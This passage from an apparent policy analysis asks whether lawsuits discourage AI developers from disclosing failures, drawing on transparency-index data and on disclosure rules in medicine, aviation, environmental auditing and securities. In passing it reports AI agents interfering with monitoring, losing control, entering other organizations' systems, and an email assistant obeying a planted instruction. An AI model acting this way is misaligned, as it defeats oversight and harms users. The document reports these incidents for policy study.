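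In the home agent example, a developer that tests, finds the flaw and leaves it in place pays an average of $2.5 million under strict liability. That is $0.5 million for the test plus 20% of $10 million for the harm. Even before any penalty for deception, this is the most expensive choice that involves a test. Never testing costs $2 million, and testing and fixing the flaw costs $1.3 million. So the critics are right that research didn't have to make Meta worse off. But a manager who doubts that the company would fix a flaw has a financial reason not to test for one.

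That doubt is most reasonable when the fix would reduce the company's revenue. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company designed its products around how often and how long people used them. He added that Meta earns nothing from people who put its products down, Ortutay and Chan report. If the fix for the home agent cost the developer $9 million in lost sales, testing and fixing would average $2.3 million, and the developer wouldn't run the test even under strict liability. The test might still be worth running for society, because some of the lost sales would go to a safer competitor. An AI company whose users form attachments to a chatbot could face the same choice, since the features that worry researchers may also bring people back.

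Not all lawyers concluded from the verdicts that companies should write less. Crowell & Moring told companies to audit their designs for features that claimants might call addictive and to document the safety considerations behind their choices. This advice is sensible for a company willing to change its design.

Outside scrutiny reduces a company's control over what anyone learns. The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* notes that researchers and advocacy groups consider independent review necessary even where companies study themselves. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the August settlement requires Meta to accept an independent auditor with broad access to its information and the right to take concerns to the states. The auditor checks that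 Meta keeps its promises, so answers to questions outside the settlement, including any about its AI products, may still depend on what Meta chooses to study.

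## Whether AI companies have disclosed less

The edits Meta's lawyers made to research on social networks don't show whether AI developers now publish less about their models. A fall in disclosure would be evidence of a chilling effect if it followed a rise in legal exposure and had no better explanation. Other common explanations are that a company wants to keep its methods from competitors, avoid helping attackers, save the cost of preparing documents, or avoid publicity that would hurt it even if nobody sued. The most convincing evidence would be that disclosure fell on the topics, or at the companies, where lawsuits had become more likely, and held steady elsewhere.

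### Three editions of a transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, is one of the few measures of disclosure that cover several years. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The researchers score each developer's main model on 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each. They cover the resources used to build the model (such as data and computing power), the model itself (including its risks), and how people use it. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), was also meant to encourage companies to share more.

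| Edition | Developers scored | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' search of public material | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports from the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 companies, researchers' search for 6 | 41 | 95 |

Much of the improvement in 2024 came from the new way of gathering information. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the same indicators for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* but asked companies to submit reports. In these reports, companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of about 17 indicators each.

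### Why the average fell in 2025

The apparent sharp turn toward secrecy in 2025 may partly reflect a change in the test. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, say that the 2025 result reversed the previous year's progress, but they kept only 9 of the 100 indicators the same and deliberately made several of the others harder to satisfy.

The group of companies also changed. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 points. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by about 6 points, from about 55 to 49, compared with 17 points for the overall average. Companies raised their 2025 scores by more than that, nearly 10 points on average, by responding to the researchers' draft scores.

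Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%. Of the companies that declined, one said it wasn't an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency didn't suit a business selling to other businesses, and a third said its team was too busy. These answers don't rule out fear of lawsuits, since a company with that fear would be unlikely to say so.

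The nine returning companies' scores also moved in different directions. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, from 56 to 72. OpenAI fell from 49 to 35, Meta from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. IBM and Writer operate under the same American liability law as OpenAI and Meta, so the law alone can't explain the difference. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks. Another possible reason is that companies selling to businesses have fewer consumers who could be injured and sue. The scores fit both explanations, although Amazon, which the researchers also class as selling to businesses, scored only 39.

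The dates are stronger evidence against the idea that the recent safety lawsuits caused the fall in scores. In May 2025, companies chose which of their models would be scored. They prepared their reports by the end of June and commented on their scores in August and September. The Raines sued OpenAI on August 26, and the state attorneys general and the four nonprofits did not sue until 2026. Most of the fall in scores therefore came before the lawsuits, though company lawyers may have expected them.

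Some companies did stop publishing useful information. Meta's technical report on Llama 2 listed the kinds of harmful output the company had considered, including self-harm and unqualified medical advice. For Llama 4, Meta published neither a technical report nor a comparable list. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how reviewers and automated systems enforced its usage rules, with penalties ranging from warnings to bans. Its 2025 card for o3 gave much less detail about enforcement. These omissions are consistent with a chilling effect, since an injured user's lawyer could use either kind of information. Wan and colleagues instead link them to AI's change from a research field into a commercial market.

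### Which risk information companies publish

Companies publish more about what their models can do than about what can go wrong. Twelve of the 13 companies in the 2025 index had released capability tests, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had tested risks before release and published the results at launch. Three had published tests of how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to good capability scores attracting customers, while reporting risks "could increase liability and the likelihood of lawsuits". The liability explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

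Another pattern in the data fits the idea that liability discourages disclosure. Every company published its terms of use and a list of prohibited uses, which may limit its liability. The terms of use can help in court because they set out how responsibility is divided between developer and user. But test results that may increase liability are scarce. Cost could explain some of this, because terms of use are cheap to write and good risk tests are expensive. Companies also withhold details that carry little legal risk. Only two released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat their capability tests.

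Differences between companies give the legal explanation less support. OpenAI and Anthropic each satisfied 60% of the indicators on risks, while Google and Meta each satisfied 20%. On safeguards built into the model, OpenAI and Anthropic each satisfied 80%, Google 40% and Meta none. OpenAI is the defendant in most of the chatbot injury cases, yet it was one of the more open companies about the risks and safeguards those cases concern.

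However, the index is poorly suited to detecting edits made for legal reasons. If a lawyer had a system card's report that a medical chatbot made 40 dosing errors in 1,000 conversations replaced with a flattering test result, the company's score might not change, because either disclosure might earn the same point.

### Training data after the copyright suits

Copyright offers a clearer test, because disclosing training data can reveal to people that they have a claim. A novelist usually can't tell whether a developer copied her book, whereas a parent whose child received a wrong dose knows about the injury. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) cites a survey for the British government's impact assessment in which 22% of artists reported that developers had trained AI on their work and 63% were unsure. British law doesn't require developers to publish which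 copyrighted works they used, so an artist may be unable to prove infringement without going to court.

Meta's experience shows that disclosing training data can lead to a lawsuit. In February 2023, its paper on the first Llama model named the datasets it had used, including Books3, a collection of pirated books. Book authors relied on that paper when they sued Meta on July 7. Eleven days later, Meta released Llama 2 and described its data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The timing suggests that the lawsuit led Meta to disclose less, although Meta had probably written most of the Llama 2 paper before it was sued.

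OpenAI's decision to withhold details of GPT-4's training data is harder to attribute to book authors' lawsuits. It released the model without those details in March 2023, citing competition and safety, and book authors first sued it that June. However, programmers had already sued it in November 2022 over its use of their code.

By 2025 most companies disclosed very little about their training data. The 13 companies satisfied an average of 15% of the indicators on basic properties of the data, such as its size and languages, and eight satisfied none. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but gave no figure in 2025.

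Wan and colleagues write that copyright litigation discourages openness about data, and they mention Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) also attributes a decline in open training data to legal uncertainty. It adds that some developers known for openness now publish most of their data instead of all of it, which lets them train on proprietary material without releasing it.

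The companies give reasons other than liability for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary and kept private to protect "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google said that describing its data could help attackers plant harmful material in it.

Companies disclosed even less about computing power than about how they acquired their data, although authors can't bring a copyright claim over the number of chips a company used. Companies satisfied 26% of the computing indicators on average, and only about 20% without the easy question of who supplied the computers, compared with 31% of the indicators on data acquisition. If lawsuits were the main reason for secrecy about data, companies should be much more open about computing power. Competition could therefore explain much of the secrecy about data as well,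 with copyright suits adding an amount that these scores can't measure.

Whatever the reason, the secrecy makes safety harder to check. For example, developers can filter training data to keep a model from learning about biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that researchers and auditors who know little about the data struggle to assess how it affects a model's safety.

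Evidence about whether liability discourages companies from disclosing training data applies only partly to failure modes. If an AI system's dosing error injures a child, the family can sue and obtain the test log even if the developer never published it, so silence about dosing errors protects a developer legally less than silence about training data does. Even proof of a chilling effect on training data disclosure would therefore not show that developers also withhold red-team results for fear of liability.

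### Candor during the lawsuits

OpenAI disclosed more about one of the subjects it was being sued over. In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, it published an addendum to GPT-5's system card about sensitive conversations, including those involving suicide and emotional dependence on the chatbot. Wan and colleagues cite the addendum as an example of OpenAI disclosing significantly more than Anthropic on a topic. OpenAI reported in the addendum that an updated model handled these conversations better than the previous one, which also gave the company useful evidence that it had responded to the problem. Bad publicity was another reason to publish. Still, if lawsuits simply made companies disclose less, OpenAI would likely have published less on this subject.

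The companies continued to release unfavorable information in 2026. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had entered other organizations' systems. These announcements are weaker evidence of voluntary candor than they seem, because those organizations could have exposed the incidents themselves, and a company that announces an incident first can explain it in its own words.

Failures inside a company are a better test of whether companies have disclosed less, since outsiders may never learn of them. In October OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interfered with monitoring, and it published research on supervising more capable models when eight states were already suing it. But a company can disclose one serious failure and withhold others, as California accuses OpenAI of doing.

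Anthropic was also candid in giving a higher risk rating in August, since nobody outside the company could have forced it to choose "low" over "very low". But it was about two months from publicly filing to sell shares, so the law against misleading investors may have encouraged this disclosure.

A company can also give up some control over what others publish about it. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that developers usually let outside evaluators see private information only under individually negotiated contracts. The public rarely sees the terms, which can give the developer substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publish without the company's approval.

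METR's right to publish matters for liability because a lawyer who wanted to soften a finding would have to persuade METR, which has its own reputation to protect. If METR reported a dangerous failure, Anthropic would also find it difficult to argue later that nobody had warned it. But an evaluator with the right to publish can still report only what the company lets it see or what it can discover for itself.

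These examples show that the most heavily sued developers have not generally gone silent about failures. A company could still cut selectively, publishing dramatic incidents involving agents while removing reports of ordinary failures that injure individual users. Finding such cuts would require comparing the published system cards with earlier drafts.

### What experts told a workshop

People who work on AI risk worry about liability. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe a workshop where 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, governance and risk calculation discussed what would happen if a developer, evaluator or government body revealed a way that AI could cause harm before anyone had a remedy. Some participants suggested legal protection for those who disclose such dangers. The paper warns that without it, people may have "strong reasons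 to suppress information" that would help others understand the risk.

This is informed opinion about incentives. The paper doesn't report how many of the 22 held this view, and it gives no example of a company that withheld a finding on legal advice. The experts also discussed damage to reputation, which can discourage disclosure even where nobody could sue. They were also concerned that a detailed description of a possible attack could help someone carry it out, so they favored sharing general findings widely and giving the sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies. A developer that followed this advice would publish less for reasons unrelated to liability.

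The interview study of data breaches is a better model for research on this question because it drew on investigators' and lawyers' accounts of their actual practice. In a similar study of AI companies, researchers could ask testers which findings they removed from system cards, who asked them to, and what reason they were given.

### Comparisons after the reporting laws

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish some of the information they used to publish voluntarily, so a longer system card may now show only that the company is obeying the law.

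A researcher who counts only the total number of findings in a developer's card could miss a chilling effect. Suppose the 2025 card contained 20 findings, including 8 of a kind that the law would later require. In 2026 the law makes the developer publish those 8 and 7 new ones. Its lawyers, worried about injury suits, remove 5 of the other 12, which are still voluntary. The new card has 22 findings, up from 20, even though the company has cut its voluntary disclosures by more than 40%.

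Compliance can also raise a transparency score without giving people much information. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to state whether their training data include copyrighted material. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) concludes that such statements are too vague to be useful to creators, since an author who reads "yes" still doesn't know whether the developer used her book. The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Wan and colleagues expected this to raise scores from 2026 onward. Such an increase wouldn't show that companies have become less afraid of lawsuits.

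Laws can influence what companies document even before regulators enforce them. Google added harmful manipulation to the risks in its safety framework, and Wan and colleagues link the change to the EU's Code of Practice, which lists the same risk. Developers that signed the code scored an average of 11 points higher on transparency than those that didn't. But the researchers doubt that the code had affected the scores by then, so the more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

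The most useful comparisons will involve failures that the new laws don't require companies to publish, such as a chatbot's dosing errors. Researchers could check whether developers that once published test results on such failures still report the same tests for newer models, and whether developers sued over those failures stop reporting sooner. They would also need to ask why each test is missing, because a developer may drop one when its models score almost perfectly and there is little left to learn from the results.

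## What happened in medicine, aviation, environmental auditing and securities

Older industries offer better evidence than AI does on whether admitting failures leads to more lawsuits and whether legal protection makes people more candid. American hospitals, pilots, factories and listed companies have worked for decades under rules that change the legal consequences of disclosure, and researchers have compared behavior before and after some of those rules took effect. Some rules keep a report out of court, while others reduce the penalty for what it reveals.

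### What hospitals told patients

*Hospital Disclosure Practices* (Lamb, Studdert and colleagues, 2003) reports a 2002 survey of risk managers at American hospitals. More than half said their hospital would always disclose a death or serious injury. But when given specific cases, the managers were much less likely to tell patients about preventable harm than about equally severe harm that the hospital couldn't have prevented. Reluctance to disclose preventable harm was twice as common at hospitals with major worries about malpractice suits.

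This looks like a chilling effect, because candor was lowest for the injuries most likely to support a successful claim. But preventable errors are also more embarrassing, and hospitals that worry about lawsuits may differ from others in many ways. And the survey recorded what managers expected to do, which may not match what their hospitals did.

### The University of Michigan's program

In July 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began admitting fault and offering compensation whenever its own investigation found that an error had injured a patient. If it found no error, it explained why and fought the claim. By February 2003 it had combined the program with its safety work, so one investigation could lead to both compensation and changes in patient care.

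*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) examined 1,131 claims made between 1995 and 2007. The table's top two rows compare the years before the program with those after February 2003. The other rows divide the claims at July 2001.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 7.03 | 4.52 |
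| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Share of closed claims that the hospital paid | 50.5% | 42.8% |

Total liability costs fell by 59% as a share of the hospital's revenue. This is the best-known evidence that hospitals can afford candor, but it comes from one hospital system with no comparison group. In 1994, Michigan had made malpractice suits harder to bring, and claims fell across the state from 2000 to 2007. Kachalia and colleagues tried to allow for such trends by using the hospital's own forecasts, in which the rate of claims was stable. Costs from 2003 to 2008 were about 39% below the forecast. Richard Boothman, who co-wrote the study, also ran the program.

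The program also combined several changes, any of which could have reduced lawsuits. The hospital gave patients an explanation, often offered them money, made its care safer and refused to settle claims it thought unfounded. The number of claims it paid fell from about 53 a year to 32. That drop is welcome if fewer patients were injured or if an honest answer satisfied them, but not if some injured patients went without compensation. Kachalia and colleagues couldn't tell which of these explained it.

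Michigan's legal position was unusual too. The university had its own insurance company and usually settled in its own name, so individual doctors rarely had a malpractice payment recorded against them. Patients could sue the university itself only in a court without juries. An admission is riskier for an AI developer facing a California jury.

Staff reported 2,660 incidents internally in the year before the program and 15,650 in the 2008 fiscal year, so making the hospital more open with patients didn't stop them from reporting. The program may not have caused the whole increase, though, since reports had already risen from 360 to 2,660 in the three years before it began.

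An AI company could copy parts of the program. If an email assistant follows a planted instruction and empties a customer's bank account, the developer can examine the logs, explain the failure and offer to repay the money. But a hospital usually admits an error to one patient, while a developer that admits a flaw in its model may be giving evidence to thousands of users at once. The Michigan results don't show how much that would cost the developer.

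### The patients who never sue

Disclosure can reduce lawsuits by calming patients who would have sued, but it can also increase them by informing patients who did not know an error had injured them. Most people injured by negligent care never make a claim, so the group that disclosure might provoke is much larger than the group it might calm.

Telling patients about medical injuries can dissuade some from suing but prompt others to sue. For example, suppose a hospital injures 1,000 patients, 100 of whom would normally sue. If disclosure persuades 40 of those 100 not to sue but prompts 90 of the other 900 to do so, the number of suits rises from 100 to 150. In *Disclosure of medical injury to patients*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2007) simulated this problem using experts' judgments about how patients would react. They concluded that forecasts of less litigation did not "withstand close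 scrutiny" and that the more pressing question was how large the increase might be.

Michigan's experience contradicts that forecast, but the simulation examined routine disclosure across American medicine, whereas Michigan paired disclosure with compensation and safety improvements. A hospital that disclosed errors and offered nothing else might get the result that Studdert and colleagues predicted. An AI developer might get the same result if it published its chatbot's dosing errors and left injured families to sue for compensation.

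Hospitals in Massachusetts later tried programs like Michigan's. Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism*, found that only 5% of the events the programs handled led to malpractice claims or lawsuits, and 91% didn't meet the criteria for compensation. Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology* counts 989 events and compares the programs' median payment, $75,000, with a national median of about $225,000 for patients who won malpractice suits. Patients who sue and win probably have more serious injuries, so the comparison makes the programs look better than it should.

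*Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted communication-and-resolution programs with similar hospitals that didn't. Earlier research had lacked a comparison group. Trends in new claims and legal defense costs improved at some of the four hospitals. Most other measures didn't change significantly, and liability trends didn't worsen at any of the four. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, called the study the most robust analysis to date in support of the programs.

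The statistics are disputed. *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims* (LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz, 2023) reported three serious flaws in the analysis. Some of the original researchers replied that they had not intended to show cause and effect. In *A Rejoinder on the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program* (2023), the critics welcomed that statement but objected to ignoring sudden jumps in outcomes right after a program starts. They also complained that a data agreement prevented outsiders from checking the results. Even on a favorable reading, four hospitals are too few to rule out a modest increase in liability.

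### Apology laws

To encourage doctors to be more candid, thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia have passed apology laws, which prevent a patient who sues from using the doctor's apology to prove fault. Most of these laws protect only expressions of sympathy, such as "I'm sorry this happened," so a patient may still be able to use a statement like "I gave you the wrong drug." A few, such as Connecticut's, also protect admissions of fault.

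Ho and Liu (2011), in *Does Sorry Work?*, used a national database of malpractice payments to compare changes in states that adopted apology laws with changes over the same years in states that didn't. The number of paid and closed claims rose by 14–15% in states with the laws. Ho and Liu argue that this was mainly because the laws made cases settle sooner, so more of them appeared in the data. Paid claims over insignificant injuries, which settle quickly anyway, fell by 16–18%. Cases involving the most severe injuries settled 19–20% faster, and payments in those cases fell by $58,000 to $73,000 each.

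The study's database left out all claims that ended without payment and all cases that were still open. The long-run estimate had to rely on only four states that had adopted a law before 2002. In those states, the effect on the number of paid claims was close to zero.

*"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) reached a less favorable conclusion about apology laws, using a national malpractice insurer's records, which included unpaid claims. The records covered 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty over eight years. For surgeons, the laws had no substantial effect on claims or payments. For doctors who didn't regularly operate, a claim was 46% more likely to become a lawsuit in states with apology laws, and the average payment more than doubled, Newswise reported.

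McMichael and colleagues attribute the difference to what patients already know. A patient can usually tell that a sponge left inside the body is an error. Someone whose illness slowly gets worse may blame bad luck until the doctor apologizes for missing a symptom. The apology can't be used as evidence in court, but the patient now knows to hire a lawyer, who can look for other evidence.

Their result for nonsurgeons rests on a fairly small group. Newswise puts the total at about 9,000 doctors, and Relias Media's *Study*, an article on an earlier version of the research, reports that three-quarters were surgeons. That leaves roughly 2,250 nonsurgeons, so a few very large payments could have affected the average. Both teams also assumed that the laws led to more apologies, without observing whether any doctor had apologized.

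Evidence from insurance premiums hasn't settled the dispute. Ho and Liu found that apology laws had almost no significant effect on premiums. McMichael (2021) later found in *Insuring Apologies* that the laws raised premiums by 10–16% in three specialties, costing an obstetrician an extra $7,200 a year.

If the laws do increase lawsuits, their narrow wording may be partly to blame. A doctor who can safely offer only sympathy may sound evasive and make the patient angrier. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019) also points to a lack of training. Apology laws come with no instructions, whereas several Massachusetts hospitals spent six to nine months preparing staff for their disclosure programs and gave doctors a phone number to call for advice at any hour. Ho and Liu tested whether laws covering admissions of fault worked differently from laws covering sympathy alone and found no difference, but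 so few states had the broader kind that the test could easily have missed one.

The comparison between surgeons and other doctors is the most useful part of this research for AI. A customer whose bank account has been emptied knows about the loss, like the patient with the sponge. But a teenager whose depression deepened over months of conversation may not suspect the chatbot until its developer publishes a finding about emotional dependence. A rule that kept the finding out of court wouldn't stop the teenager's family from learning of it, so the developer's lawyers would still have a reason to object to publication.

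### The Patient Safety Act

Congress protected a different kind of medical candor in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Hospitals may voluntarily send reports of errors and near misses to patient safety organizations, which look for patterns across many hospitals. Reports that a hospital prepares for this purpose are confidential and privileged, with a narrow exception for evidence of a crime. An injured patient generally can't obtain them in discovery or show them to a jury. A hospital also can't punish an employee for making a report in good faith.

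The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record, bills or anything else the hospital keeps separately from the reporting system. A patient who received the wrong dose can still prove it from the chart and can question the nurse who gave it. A similar privilege for AI developers would protect an analysis that a developer wrote for an outside safety body, but probably not the test log its engineers use every day.

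Courts have disagreed about records that state law requires a hospital to keep. Florida's voters gave patients a constitutional right to see records of harmful medical incidents, and in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017) the state's supreme court held that the federal privilege did not override that right. Hospitals in other states couldn't be sure which reports the privilege protected.

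The federal health department's inspector general reported in 2019 that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization and that nearly all of those found it valuable. Some hospitals said uncertainty about the legal protections was a problem. These figures measure participation and satisfaction, not how many errors hospitals would have reported without the privilege or whether patients became safer.

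### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descending toward Dulles Airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided hitting the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system to warn other airlines' crews.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the FAA, which could suspend their licenses. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report of an incident. NASA's analysts may ask the sender for more details, then remove names and other identifying information before adding the report to a public database.

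A person who files a report gets two kinds of protection. The FAA won't use the report as evidence against them unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it will still record the violation but won't fine the pilot or suspend their license. To avoid these penalties, the pilot must have reported within ten days and must not have committed another violation in the previous five years. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it can't involve an accident, a crime or a lack of competence.

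NASA has received more than a million reports. The protections probably helped, but nobody ran an experiment comparing pilots with and without them. The deadline also gives pilots a reason to report incidents they think the FAA may discover, so the system may attract more reports about visible mistakes than hidden ones.

Danish air traffic controllers used to risk punishment for incidents they reported, and journalists could obtain the reports. In 2001 parliament made reporting confidential and barred punishing people for incidents they reported, except after accidents, sabotage or negligence caused by drugs or alcohol. Reports to Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, rose from about 15 in the year before the change to more than 900 in the first year after it, according to Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg of Naviair.

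That increase is too large and sudden to be a coincidence, but the same law also made reporting compulsory and allowed the authorities to punish people who failed to report. The numbers don't show how much of the increase came from the protection and how much from the duty to report. The new system also collected a wider range of events than the old one.

### What a count of reports can't show

A rise in reports does not prove that a system has become safer or more dangerous, though people often treat it as proof of one or the other. Suppose air traffic controllers have 1,000 near misses in a year and report 2% of them, or 20. The next year they have 800 near misses and report 60%, or 480. Reports have risen 24-fold while near misses have fallen by a fifth. If near misses had instead risen to 1,200 and controllers had reported 40% of them, there would also have been 480 reports.

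To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. In aviation, radar can show how often aircraft came too close, and accidents are hard to hide. NASA warns users of its database not to treat the number of reports about a problem as a measure of how common it is.

AI has few such independent measures. OpenAI told California about more than 80 losses of control, which could reflect unusually dangerous agents or unusually good monitoring. If a new law doubled the number of incidents that developers reported, the total alone would not show whether safety had improved.

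Aviation's record is also mainly about protecting individuals. A pilot who reports a mistake worries about their license and career, and sends the report directly to NASA without asking the airline's lawyers. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a tester who could report a failure to an outside body, rather than a company deciding what to put in a system card. Many aviation reports describe incidents in which nobody was hurt, so no victim would want the report as evidence.

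### Factories that audit themselves

The protections in environmental law cover companies, so they are a closer comparison for AI developers. A company that checks its own compliance may find that it has been breaking the law, and the government can then use the audit report to help punish it. Beginning with Oregon in 1993, more than 20 states responded by making audit reports privileged, giving companies immunity from penalties for violations they disclosed, or both.

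The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed those privileges and offered lower penalties instead. Under its Audit Policy, in effect since 1996, a company must usually disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it and correct it within 60. The EPA then drops the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was, but it can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the law. Repeat violations and those that caused serious actual harm don't qualify. The policy doesn't prevent neighbors from suing over pollution.

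Suppose a factory saved $200,000 by not installing a filter, and the EPA would add $300,000 for the seriousness of the violation. If the factory discloses the violation, it pays $200,000 instead of $500,000. If it stays silent, it pays the $500,000 only if the EPA finds out, so silence costs $50,000 on average when the chance of discovery is 10% and $250,000 when it is 50%. In this example, disclosing costs less on average only if the chance of discovery is above 40%.

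Companies appear to respond to that calculation. In *Coerced Confessions*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the Audit Policy if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and also if state law gave them immunity. In *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, Sarah Stafford (2007) found more disclosure among hazardous-waste facilities that regulators inspected often. These studies compare facilities that regulators had chosen to inspect with others. Regulators tend to choose facilities with problems, so inspections may not explain all of the difference in disclosure.

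Stafford also found that regulators were less likely to inspect a facility after it disclosed a violation. That could be a sensible reward for honesty, or it could let a company report something minor to keep inspectors away from something worse. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, gives a reason to worry about the second possibility. Compared with violations that the EPA found itself, those that companies disclosed were typically minor and more often concerned paperwork than emissions.

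A later study by Toffel and Short, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), was more encouraging. It found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance, which suggests that regulators were right to inspect them less. But in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel had found that companies were more likely to keep such commitments under heavy regulatory surveillance, and less likely to if they had poor records. Audits alone may achieve little, since Mary Evans, Lirong Liu and Stafford (2011) found that they had no significant long-term effect on hazardous-waste compliance among Michigan manufacturers.

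The disclosures that Pfaff and Sanchirico examined suggest that an AI developer offered lower penalties for reporting its own failures might disclose a late form or a minor labeling error and keep quiet about dosing errors. A regulator could discourage this by refusing credit for trivial disclosures and checking some test logs itself. But no American agency routinely inspects AI developers' tests for everyday failures like dosing errors, so developers mostly don't face the threat of inspection that made factories report their own violations.

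### Forecasts after the 1995 securities reform

Public companies often give investors forecasts of their sales or profits. If a forecast proved wrong and the share price fell, investors could sue, claiming that managers had misled them. Congress tried to reduce such suits with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Its safe harbor protects a company from private suits over a forward-looking statement if the company identifies it as such and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without the warnings, investors must prove that the company actually knew the statement was false. The safe harbor doesn't cover initial public offerings, so it doesn't protect Anthropic's IPO registration statement.

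Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson compared forecasts by 523 computer and drug companies before and after the reform in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (2001). They reported that more companies issued forecasts after the reform, that the average number of forecasts rose, and that the forecasts did not become noticeably less accurate. The increase was larger among companies at greater risk of being sued. The late-1990s technology boom could have produced the overall increase, but it wouldn't easily explain that difference.

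In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009) studied 827 class actions over disclosure, filed between 1996 and 2005, and found that companies gave investors less information after being sued. The lawsuits may not be the only cause. Investors usually sue after bad news, and a struggling company may stop making forecasts because its future has become hard to predict. Still, of the research in these fields, this study is the closest to a direct test of whether being sued makes a company disclose less.

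Other evidence suggests that the risk of being sued makes companies disclose more bad news. A company that conceals a problem keeps its share price too high, and everyone who buys shares before the problem is revealed may have a claim. Suppose the price is $5 too high and investors buy a million shares a month. If the company reveals the problem after one month, it may owe them $5 million. If it waits six months, it may owe $30 million. Joel Houston and colleagues (2019), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, studied court rulings that made shareholder class actions easier or harder to bring. When the risk of a suit fell, companies issued fewer forecasts than similar companies elsewhere, mainly because those with bad news issued fewer.

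Thomas Bourveau and colleagues (2018) found that companies disclosed more after states restricted derivative suits, in which shareholders sue managers on the company's behalf. The kind of lawsuit may explain the difference. Quick disclosure limits what a company owes in a class action but doesn't protect managers in the same way against a claim that they ran the company badly.

An AI developer has a similar reason to warn parents early about dosing errors, though a system card that parents never read wouldn't limit the developer's liability. The safe harbor for forecasts doesn't fit either document well, because 40 errors in 1,000 conversations is a fact about the past. The developer could claim similar protection only for a prediction, such as an expected error rate for its next model.

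### Who reports, and to whom

The rules differ in ways that affect what AI policymakers can borrow from them.

| System | Who reports | Who reads the report | Do victims keep their claims? | Can a regulator inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan's hospital program | The hospital | The injured patient | Yes, unless they accept a settlement | Yes |
| Patient Safety Act | Hospitals and their staff | Patient safety organizations | Yes, but without the privileged report | Yes |
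| NASA's reporting system | Pilots, controllers and other workers | NASA, then the public without names | Yes | Yes |
| Denmark's 2001 law | Controllers and pilots | Aviation authorities, in confidence | Yes | Yes |
| EPA Audit Policy | The company | The EPA | Yes | Yes |
| Safe harbor for forecasts | The company | Investors | Only if they can overcome the safe harbor | Yes |

Each of these systems operates alongside a regulator with its own powers to investigate, and all but the safe harbor leave victims' claims largely intact. They therefore don't show what would happen if AI developers received broad protection from lawsuits in an industry with little routine inspection.

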